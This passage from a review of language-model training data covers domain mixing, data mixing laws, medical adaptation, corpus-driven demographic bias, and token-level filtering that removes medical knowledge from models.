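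When asked for named equations, Galactica wrote 68.2% correctly, against 49.0% for a version of GPT-3. It scored 20.4% on the MATH competition problems, while PaLM, a general Google model more than four times as large, scored 8.8%. On school subjects it often scored lower than Chinchilla, a smaller general model, as in high-school biology (69.4% against 80.3%). Taylor and colleagues suspect that a corpus of research papers contains little basic knowledge because researchers assume their readers already have it.

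Meta put a public demonstration of Galactica, its scientific language model, online in November 2022 and withdrew it within days, after users showed that it wrote fluent but false scientific text. Choosing the corpus carefully had not prevented this. Kalai and Vempala later showed that a model can produce false statements even if every statement in its corpus is true.

For Minerva, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM and continued its pretraining. Mathematical web pages and papers from the preprint server arXiv each made up 47.5% of the new mixture, with 38.5 billion tokens between them. The other 5% was general text. The team kept formulas intact when cleaning the web pages. Because PaLM is the base model at each size, the scores show the net effect of the added training:

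| Parameters | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva | School word problems (GSM8K), PaLM | School word problems, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

The largest model improved a lot on competition problems but very little on school problems. It trained on 26 billion additional tokens and the smallest on 164 billion, so the table does not isolate the effect of model size.

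In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a known set of mathematical pages and used it to find similar pages on the web. They added examples from newly discovered mathematical sites to the classifier's training set and repeated the search. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. They started their 7-billion-parameter model from a code model, which they found better for mathematics than a general one, though experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest the opposite. They then trained it on 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from the new corpus. It scored 36.2% on MATH, slightly more than the 540-billion-parameter Minerva.

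To compare corpora, the DeepSeek team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each of four for 150 billion tokens. Dividing 150 billion by the size of each corpus gives the approximate number of passes:

| Corpus | Tokens | Passes | School word problems | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | | | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
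| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 billion | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

The scores rise with corpus size, so heavy repetition of the smaller corpora could explain some of the differences. It does not explain all of them, because the new corpus was already ahead of Proof-Pile-2 at 50 billion tokens, when the model had seen Proof-Pile-2 only once. The team also concluded that arXiv papers brought no notable improvement in mathematics. The results for MathPile, which is over 85% arXiv papers, are consistent with that conclusion, but the model went through it 17 times. Minerva improved with a mixture that was almost half arXiv, though the web pages in the other half may account for most of the improvement.

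General models now train on far more science than these specialised ones did. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has 805 billion tokens of academic documents, about nine times Galactica's 88 billion tokens of papers. These documents make up less than 14% of Olmo 3's mixture.

### Mixing a small domain set into pretraining

Organisations with a small specialised dataset usually finetune an existing model on it. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues for including the data in pretraining as well. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly general text mixed with one of three domain sets: chemistry, mathematical proofs or music in symbolic notation. Each set had about 300 million tokens and made up between 0.1% and 5% of pretraining. The researchers then finetuned each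 model on its own domain set.

The number of passes over a set during pretraining is

passes = share × training tokens / tokens in the set

If domain text makes up 2% of 200 billion training tokens, the model trains on 4 billion domain tokens, or about 13 passes over a set of 300 million. A 1% share gives about 7 passes and a 5% share about 33.

For comparison, the researchers finetuned models that had seen only general text in pretraining. They let these models repeat the domain set for as long as held-out loss kept falling, so the mixed models did not win merely because the others had too little practice. The best results for each domain were:

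| Domain | Reduction in held-out loss after finetuning | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Part of the gap between 1B and 3B models closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The last column compares the gain from mixing with the gain from tripling the number of parameters. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the domain only during finetuning. It came close on music but not on chemistry. The reductions in loss are small, but they came with some gains in accuracy. A 2% share of domain data raised scores by up to 6 points on a multiple-choice version of MATH and by up to 4 points on a test of music theory.

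DatologyAI attributes the benefit mainly to reduced overfitting. During finetuning the model trains only on domain text, and held-out loss began to rise after roughly five passes. In pretraining, the general text around each domain document keeps the model from memorising it, even over tens of passes. A model that has already learned the domain also needs smaller changes in finetuning, so it forgets less of its general knowledge. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into the finetuning data did not give the same benefit.

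The method helps most when ordinary pretraining covers the domain poorly. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, the gain from early translation data rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese in the rest of the corpus fell from 10% to 0.1%. But which of the three specialised domains was closest to the general corpus depended on the measure of textual similarity used. Only the loss of an ordinary model after finetuning ranked the gains correctly, and measuring it requires training a model.

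The best share also fell as training went on, from 10% below 30 billion tokens to 2% past 240 billion. With very small sets, even tiny shares cause too much repetition. At a 0.1% share, a run of 200 billion tokens makes 67 passes over a 3-million-token set. Adding a 30-million-token set at 1% during only the last 20 billion tokens worked better than using it throughout. The advice to add domain data as early as possible therefore holds only for sets large enough for the planned run.

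### Early exposure and later forgetting

Early exposure can have an effect that doesn't show up in tests at first. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text, trained them on music until held-out loss stopped improving, and then finetuned them on chemistry to see how much music they forgot. For some models, pretraining also included one pass through part or all of the music data.

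Right after the music stage, early exposure made almost no difference to loss on music, but after the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less. Feng and colleagues found the same advantage when they replaced the music stage with one that taught instruction following, and in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ in how well they keep the ability after finetuning for another purpose.

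In that experiment, models with early exposure were trained on the music data more times in total. A second experiment removed this advantage by training every model on each music document exactly once, either in pretraining or afterwards. Moving more of the data into pretraining worsened performance on music immediately after training but improved retention. Splitting the data gave a better balance than putting all of it in either stage. These results are differences in loss on small models. The study also shares a researcher and two datasets with *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, so the two are not fully independent.

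### When to start midtraining

Midtraining adds domain data after pretraining has begun but before finetuning. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, switching to different data mixtures partway through. They then finetuned the models and measured loss.

Each kind of specialized data helped mainly in its own domain. For the 1-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 12% mathematics cut loss on school word problems from 0.942 to 0.851, and one with 20% code cut loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888. Code barely helped with the word problems, and mathematics did not help with Python. General instruction data had almost no effect on any of the four target tasks.

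Mixing specialised data with general text also worked better than switching completely to specialised data. In the 160-million-parameter model, Python loss was 2.134 with 20% code and 2.219 with 100% code, and the model trained on the mixture kept more of its performance on general web text. However, the mixture began after 12.6 billion tokens and the complete switch only after 83 billion, so the comparison does not separate the effect of keeping general text from that of starting early.

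Liu, Neubig and Xiong tested timing more directly by varying both the starting point and the share of code. With an early start, 80% code gave the lowest loss on code. When they waited until 105 billion tokens, 80% did substantially worse than 10%, even though it supplied eight times as much code. Liu, Neubig and Xiong suggest that a model becomes less able to absorb an abrupt change as training proceeds. Updates to the model also get smaller towards the end of the run, which may be part of the reason.

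The evidence for late additions is stronger in larger models. *Does your data spark joy?* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens did best when its developers raised the share of domain data during the last 10–20% of training. Scores rose by up to 8.3 points on school word problems and 6.9 on MMLU. *PRISM* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model gained most in mathematics, code and science when midtraining came after it had been trained to handle long documents, although earlier midtraining also helped.

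These results conflict less than they seem to. In the small-model experiments, starting early meant that the model trained on much more code at a given share of the data mix. Developers of large models often have limited good domain data, and saving it for the end lets them use a high share without repeating it many times. One study also measures loss after finetuning, while the others measure benchmark accuracy. None of them supports a single best starting point for all domains and budgets.

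### Predicting the best shares from small runs

Developers who compare mixtures on small models, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, must extrapolate the results to the full run. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found a simple formula for this. If a corpus has M domains with shares r₁, …, r_M, the held-out loss on domain i is approximately

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢ_M r_M)

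Here cᵢ is the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, kᵢ scales the part that can change, and tᵢⱼ describes how text from domain j affects loss on domain i. A lower tᵢⱼ means the text helps more.

Suppose the loss on mathematics has c = 1.0 and k = 1.2, and t is −3 for mathematical text, −0.5 for code and 0 for web text. A mixture of 10% mathematics, 20% code and 70% web text gives an exponent of −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 and a loss of 1.0 + 1.2 × 0.67 = 1.80. Moving 10 points from web text to mathematics lowers the loss to 1.60. Moving another 10 points lowers it to 1.44, a smaller drop than the first.

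Because the shares add up to 1, adding the same number to every t and rescaling k leaves all predictions unchanged. Only the differences between the t values are meaningful, as one would expect when the budget is fixed and adding more of one kind of data means using less of another.

Ye and colleagues trained models on mixtures of code, books and web pages. They chose the law's coefficients to best match the losses measured for 24 mixtures, then tested the law on 8 others. Its predictions were off by an average of about 0.04 for code and under 0.01 for books and web pages. A constant guess halfway between the highest and lowest losses was off by 0.88 for code, 0.13 for books and 0.10 for web pages.

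A developer then weights each domain by importance, adds up the weighted predictions and finds the shares that minimise the total. This law applies to one model size and one length of training. To extend it to larger runs, Ye and colleagues first fit separate curves to predict how each tested mixture would perform with more training and more parameters, and then fit the mixing law to those predictions. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the chosen mixture matched the performance of the default mixture trained for 48% more steps.

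That result concerns loss. *BiMix* (2024), which proposes a competing law, reports that a model trained on Ye and colleagues' mixture learned faster than one trained on the default mixture but did about equally well on benchmark tasks. It also points out that the number of coefficients in their law grows with the square of the number of domains. Each of M domains needs M + 2 coefficients, so the 22 domains of the Pile would need 528. Fitting that many takes a large number of training runs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, blame the inconsistent performance of existing mixing methods on inaccurate coefficients.

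Later formulas, such as those in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), include model size and training length. Other methods leave these out and assume that small and large runs rank mixtures in the same order. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, identifies this assumption as the core of RegMix, a popular method. The assumption can fail badly when scientific data is scarce.

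### Why short runs overrate scarce data

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with either 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. They searched for the share of Wikipedia or biomedical text that gave the lowest held-out loss in that domain. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on about 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia text, which meant nearly five passes over the articles.

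A run one-sixteenth as long has only 232 million tokens. At the same 15% share, training would cover less than a third of the Wikipedia set, and even training only on Wikipedia would go through it just twice. Repetition therefore does almost no harm in the short run, and the best short-run mixture contained no web text. Using that mixture in the full run would mean going through the articles 32 times. The short run's prediction for the share of web text was off by 0.85.

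The remedy is to shrink the small set along with the run. If training tokens T and set size n are both divided by S, the number of passes at share h stays the same:

(T/S × h) / (n/S) = T × h / n

In the example, the short run would use only one-sixteenth of the Wikipedia articles, about 7 million tokens. This cut the error from 0.85 to 0.10, and from 0.70 to 0.15 for biomedical abstracts.

Extrapolating from several short experiments of different lengths also works, but uses more tokens. For the largest model and Wikipedia, extrapolating from two lengths reduced the uncontrolled method's error to 0.09 but used 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tested, compared with 6% for the single controlled run. With four lengths, the uncontrolled method was more accurate (0.014 against 0.109) but used 94% of the full token budget.

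The remedy failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. Its best full-length mixture repeated the articles about 24 times, so shrinking the set left too little distinct text. With two small sets at once, runs at one short length were not enough for any model tested, although runs at two lengths identified the best mixture for a 757-million-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues measured only loss on the scarce domains, which favours those domains in the choice of mixture. They did not test Ye and colleagues' law, but they know of no published method that accounts for repetition of each source.

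The number of passes at which repetition becomes harmful varies. The best mixture for Zhou and colleagues' two largest models repeated the scarce text about five times, while DatologyAI's 1-billion-parameter model still benefited from 13 passes or more. DatologyAI used a larger domain dataset and spread the repeats over a run about 50 times as long. Judging a corpus by its composition therefore requires knowing each source's share and size, and the length of training.

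### Shares too small to learn from

Small shares can fail for a different reason. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These facts occur nowhere else and follow no rule, so the model can only memorise them.

A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10–25% of its training data. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, which included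 each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever lowers the average loss most. Suppose one unit of capacity lowers loss by a if the model uses it for biographies, and by w if it uses it for web text. With a biography share of r, learning biographies pays only if

r × a > (1 − r) × w

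The share must exceed one-third if a is twice w, but only one-eleventh, or about 9%, if a is ten times w. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so w is lower for them and the critical share falls. The full theory predicts that the critical share follows a power law in model size, and experimental results matched this prediction, including in a test with facts from Wikipedia.

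The same reasoning explains why discarding data can help. With fewer biographies in the same share of training, each one appears more often, so storing it lowers the loss by more. In the experiments, models below the threshold memorised significantly more biographies in total after the team removed some at random. Rewriting the facts in a more compact form had a similar effect.

Thresholds are a problem for mixing laws because a smooth exponential cannot represent a sudden jump. They can also make a fact-dense set look useless in tests on a small model when a larger one would learn it. Repetition misleads developers in the opposite direction, since a scarce set can look better in a short run than it will in a long one. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also treats competition for capacity as one of two main reasons loss responds to a mixture as it does, and its predicted mixtures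 gave lower held-out loss than those from Ye and colleagues' law.

The critical shares in these experiments do not apply directly to scientific text. The invented biographies are an extreme case because they are dense with facts that nothing else in the corpus supports. Papers and textbooks repeat one another, and web pages restate many of their findings. Papers and textbooks also contain methods and patterns that a model can reuse, which may be why 1–5% of chemistry or proofs was enough to help DatologyAI's models. But learned skills can have thresholds too. When Gu and colleagues replaced the documents about slopes in a mathematical corpus with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points, accuracy again stayed low until the share of examples or the model was large enough, then rose sharply.

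## Biomedical corpora: adding medical text and taking it out

PubMed, a database run by the US National Library of Medicine, holds the abstracts of biomedical papers, and its sister archive PubMed Central holds full articles. Some researchers have added this text to the training of general models to make medical ones, and the models have often changed surprisingly little. Others have trained models on corpora without it and found large effects.

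### Models trained only on PubMed

The best-known early medical models were encoders, which read a whole passage to label or classify it and do not write text. They learn by guessing hidden words in a passage rather than the next token. BioBERT is a version of BERT, Google's general encoder, with further pretraining on biomedical papers. In 2021, Gu and colleagues presented PubMedBERT, which was instead trained from scratch on PubMed, with a tokenizer built from the same text.

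The argument for starting from scratch was mainly about vocabulary. A general tokenizer may split a drug's name into several meaningless fragments, and continued pretraining normally keeps that tokenizer. Gu and colleagues considered this mismatch the main obstacle to adapting a general model.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) compares PubMedBERT with versions of ModernBERT, a newer general encoder, on 11 English biomedical tasks. The score is F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds.

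| Encoder | Biomedical training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | No added stage | 74.9 |
| PubMedBERT | From scratch on PubMed | 77.0 |
| ModernBERT | Continued, about 10 billion tokens | 77.3 |
| ModernBERT | Continued, about 50 billion tokens | 77.7 |

The adapted general model did slightly better than PubMedBERT despite its general vocabulary, but it also has a newer design that can process 8,192 tokens at once, compared with PubMedBERT's 512. On a task with long clinical documents, PubMedBERT scored 52% and the adapted models about 61%. PubMedBERT still scored highest on three tasks with short texts, including finding mentions of diseases.

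Touchent and de la Clergerie also switched the encoder to next-token prediction for most of the added training, which raised the average by a further 0.3–0.8 points in English and 1.2–2.8 in French. They suggest that the English model gained less because its original corpus probably already contained biomedical papers, while the French model had been trained only on general web text. But ordinary continued pretraining on about 10 billion tokens helped roughly as much in English (2.4 points) as in French (2.2). Neither comparison is conclusive, because the tasks differ between the languages.

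### Ten medical models against their base models

Developers of medical models that generate text have usually taken a general model, such as Llama 2, and continued pretraining it on PubMed papers, sometimes adding clinical guidelines, exam questions or conversations. They have often reported better results on medical exams, but they have not always compared the new model with the one they started from.

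*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison for seven medical models and found that most did not consistently improve on their base models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to ten models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and added questions about clinical notes, the records doctors write about their patients.

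The team chose a prompt for each model separately. For tests with three worked examples, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of examples, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how much the difference in accuracy could vary by chance. They counted a medical model as better only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero.

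| Questions | Condition | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge | After finetuning on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
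| Clinical notes | After finetuning on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The most striking result, 26.7% wins against 56.7% losses, comes from only 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets). Two of the datasets test the same skill, working out what an abbreviation in a note stands for. In the other clinical-note datasets, three examples were too long to fit in most models' prompts.

Some losses also came from the format of the answers. The medical model BioMedGPT-LM-7B often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues allowed the models to output only the letter of an answer, the loss rate on clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, fell to 43.3% and the win rate rose to 33.3%. With no examples, the medical models then won slightly more often than they lost. The results are therefore good evidence that the added training brought no consistent benefit,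 but weaker evidence that it did harm.

### Why the gains disappeared

Much of the reported improvement came from how developers had compared the models. Jeong and colleagues repeated their analysis using the medical model's preferred prompt for both models and counting every difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. The medical models' win rate on knowledge questions rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when the prompt included no examples.

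Changing only the prompt could reverse a result. With three examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel-70B never beat its base model on knowledge questions and lost 36.4% of the time. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% of the time and never lost. On one set of questions, the prompt formats chosen for the two models differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash signs marked the words "Question" and "Answer".

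The base models' original training data may also have included much of the same text. *The Pile* (2021) introduced a general corpus that includes PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts. The developers of the Llama and Mistral base models did not disclose enough about their corpora for anyone to check the overlap.

The results after finetuning are consistent with this explanation. The medical models improved on knowledge questions by an average of 1.6 points, so they had learned something from the extra PubMed text. Models adapted from Llama 2 generally won more often than those adapted from the newer Llama 3, whose corpus may have covered medicine better. Clinical-Camel, adapted from Llama 2 but trained on only 20,000 PubMed articles, won none of these comparisons.

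PubMed papers are also a poor match for clinical notes, which are full of shorthand, abbreviations and grammatical errors. The two models that did best on notes without examples were Clinical-Camel, which won 87.5% of its comparisons, and Med42-v1-70B, which won 75%. Both had trained on conversations or questions with answers, while their shared base model had not been trained to follow instructions. Given three examples of the expected format, Clinical-Camel won on none of the three datasets, and Med42 still won on two. Part of their apparent advantage in understanding clinical notes therefore came from training in how to answer.

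Jeong and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 only on questions with fixed answers, so medical training might still help a model write discharge instructions or advise a patient. The improvement in ModernBERT shows that medical text can help a small encoder that developers then finetune. For a large general model, a medical label or a long list of biomedical sources is not enough to predict better performance.

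### Diseases and demographic groups

A medical answer can also be wrong because a model associates a disease too strongly with one group of people. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of such errors in training text. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, they searched RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, for mentions of 18 diseases and counted the words for race and gender within a 100-word window around each mention. Terms for Black people made up 46% of the race terms near diseases, although Black people were about 12% of the US population. Terms for Hispanic people made up 8%, although Hispanic people were 19% of the population.

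These counts do not translate directly into stereotypes. The word "black" often refers to a colour, and writers may mention a patient's race less often when the patient is white. Corpus frequency explained only some of the errors in cases GPT-4 wrote. The corpus slightly overrepresented Black patients with hypertension and GPT-4's cases greatly overrepresented them, but GPT-4's cases also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, whom the corpus underrepresented. GPT-4's training data is undisclosed, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for it.

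In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) avoided that last problem by testing Pythia and Mamba models trained only on the Pile. They counted how often 89 diseases appeared near terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaged the results over ten wordings and ranked the groups for each disease. For 15 diseases, they could also rank groups by prevalence in a US health survey.

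To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Five groups form ten pairs. If two rankings agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, τ is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence at any model size (τ near zero). They usually matched the counts from the Pile more closely, especially for gender, but often differed from them on which racial group came first. Indigenous people were second to last in the Pile counts for 86 of 89 diseases, while the models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost all of them. Larger models also followed the Pile's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones.

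The comparison with prevalence is flawed for racial groups, because the number of patients in a group depends on the group's size as well as its rate of disease. Suppose one group makes up 60% of a population and 10% of its members have a disease, while another makes up 1% and 15% of its members have it. Accurate patient records would mention the first group 40 times as often, although the disease is more common in the second. The test sentence says who the patients "usually" are, so a model that ranks the first group highest is correct, even though it disagrees with the survey ranking. Men and women are about equally numerous, so the low agreement for gender is more convincing evidence that the models lack medical knowledge.

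Chen and colleagues also tested models with other training data, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. None had a τ above 0.35 with real prevalence. Continued pretraining on medical text noticeably changed some rankings but did not bring them closer to the survey. The results also depended on the language of the sentence, with Qwen1.5 models favouring Asian patients in Chinese and English, and Black patients in Spanish and French.

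More recent models still have trouble representing whole populations. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) analysed 28,800 responses from four models simulating people in mental health assessments. The simulated people did not match the epidemiology of any real population. Differences between demographic groups explained about 70% of the variation in average scores, while differences between models explained 1.5%. The models may have produced similar scores because their training data were similar, but the study did not examine their corpora.

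### A curated corpus and a test of opioid prescribing

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) used HC4, a corpus of 89 billion tokens, to test whether training only on carefully chosen medical sources avoids the biases of web text. They work at M42, the Abu Dhabi company that also makes the Med42 models.

HC4 consists almost entirely of research literature. Papers found through OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works, make up 43.6% of it, and biomedical papers from Semantic Scholar make up 30.9%. Clinical guidelines account for about 0.03%, and the listed sources include no patient records. The team kept English texts with licences that allow commercial use and removed duplicates. These steps don't involve checking whether claims are true, so planted medical misinformation could remain.

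The team trained nine small models, with 124 to 179 million parameters, one for each pairing of three model designs with three corpora: HC4 and two collections of general text, FineWeb and SlimPajama. Each model trained on 89 billion tokens, so the study controls for the amount of training better than most comparisons of medical and general models, although each corpus had its own tokenizer.

For the prescribing test, Maslenkova and colleagues took exam cases about patients in pain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each case for patients of different ethnicities, genders and ages, and wrote a neutral version that left out the attribute being tested. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to various pain medicines. Their score for a group was

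net bias = medicines with a significantly higher probability − medicines with a significantly lower one

If mentioning a patient's ethnicity raised the probability of six medicines and lowered that of two, the score was +4. The results for some groups were:

| Patients | Models trained on HC4 | Models trained on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | Tended to overprescribe | Tended to underprescribe opioids |
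| Black | Tended to overprescribe | Tended to underprescribe, particularly non-opioids |
| Children | Overprescribed opioids | Mostly overprescribed opioids, but less markedly |
| Young adults | Overprescribed, but less | Overprescribed |
| Elderly | Strongly underprescribed opioids | Tended to overprescribe pain relief |

Curation changed the bias without removing it. The HC4 models had the strongest tendency to overprescribe when a prompt mentioned ethnicity, but they underprescribed less often than the others. They also generally wrote in a more neutral tone than the other models when continuing Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnicities. A developer who ran only the Wikipedia test might have concluded that medical curation had removed the bias.

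"Overprescribe" here means that the model gave a medicine a higher probability than in the neutral case, whether or not a doctor would consider the prescription wrong. Most models overprescribed for both women and men, which a preference for one over the other cannot explain, so some of the effect may come from adding any description of the patient. The score also counts a tiny but consistent change as much as a large one.

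The patterns also depended on model design, even when the corpus was the same, so an audit of HC4 could not have predicted all the results. Maslenkova and colleagues expect that some of this sensitivity might fade in larger models but have not tested it.

### Taking medicine out of the corpus

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because small models know too little about dangerous subjects for a useful test. They aimed to remove medical ability and keep everything else, including biology, which overlaps with medicine.

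They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. In early trials with the ordinary FineWeb corpus, even their largest models had done poorly on medical tests, so there would have been little medical ability to remove.

A document filter keeps or discards whole pages. One page in Rathi and Radford's data describes growing vegetables without soil and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. Keeping the page leaves some medical text in the corpus, while discarding it also removes the text about farming. A token filter can remove just the medical words. They tried two versions of this filter. Loss masking kept medical tokens in the context but did not train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never received them as input.

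To compare the methods, they trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did. The main results for the 1.8-billion-parameter models were:

| Measure | Token removal | Document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which filtering reduced the value of training compute for medical text | Over 7,000 | About 30 |
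| Accuracy on two sets of medical exam questions | Near chance | Near chance, but somewhat higher on one set |
| Further medical training needed to match the unfiltered model, relative to a leading unlearning method | 13 times as much | 1.5 times as much |

The first row shows loss in terms of compute. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the compute. The factor grew with model size because larger unfiltered models learned more medicine and the filtered models did not keep up.

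The figure of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when developers increase parameters and data together, the smallest model used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute. A model that used 1/7,000 would be smaller than any in the series. The test scores do not depend on this calculation, and they also show that the filtered models had lost most of their medical ability.

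On open-ended health questions, the models trained with token filtering gave correct answers 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model. One response described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The models' answers to ordinary questions did not get noticeably worse. Multiple-choice scores in science and other non-medical subjects also stayed about the same, apart from a slight fall in biology after token filtering.

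Jeong and colleagues found that adding medical text improved medical performance little, while Rathi and Radford found that removing it reduced performance a great deal. Both results make sense if medical text helps less as a model sees more of it, as in Ye and colleagues' mixing law. A general corpus may already contain enough medical text to provide most of the benefit, so removing all of it would lose that benefit, while adding more PubMed papers would help only a little. The two studies used models of very different sizes, so this explanation still needs a direct test that varies the share of medical text from zero upwards in a single series of models.

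### How the filter identifies medical tokens

Labelling documents by subject is fairly easy, but nobody has a large collection of text with a label on every token. Rathi and Radford produced labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular theme. They used an existing one for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, and proceeded as follows:

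1. One Claude model wrote a short description of what each feature responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
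3. They extended the label to a neighbouring token if any medical feature responded to it at all, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified.

The third step captures whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", for example, "catheter" is clearly medical, but "insert the" is part of the same instruction.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words after a token can matter as much as those before it in showing whether "virus", for example, means a disease or malicious software. Training these small models partly on PubMed improved the classifier, as did making them larger. The final version had an F1 of 0.894 on web text.

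The classifier mislabels some text. When the researchers reversed some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this also hurts performance on everything else. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly less well than those trained on token labels, so the training labels can be less precise.

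### Recognising a subject without knowing it

A model that has never seen medical text might be harder to control when someone asks a medical question. Earlier studies had found that models that had seen less toxic language were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing medical text causes a similar problem by finetuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally.

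The model with token removal best learned to distinguish health questions from ordinary ones. It refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

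This is probably because a model can easily recognise terms it has never trained on, and can learn to refuse whenever it meets them without understanding them. Toxic text is different because it mostly uses ordinary words in a harmful way. In another test, the filtered models' internal activity distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but it was worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model could therefore learn to refuse all medical questions, but it probably couldn't learn to refuse only those about one dangerous specialty.

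These results come from small models. Rathi and Radford note that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from documents supplied with a question.

### Hazardous biology in language and protein models

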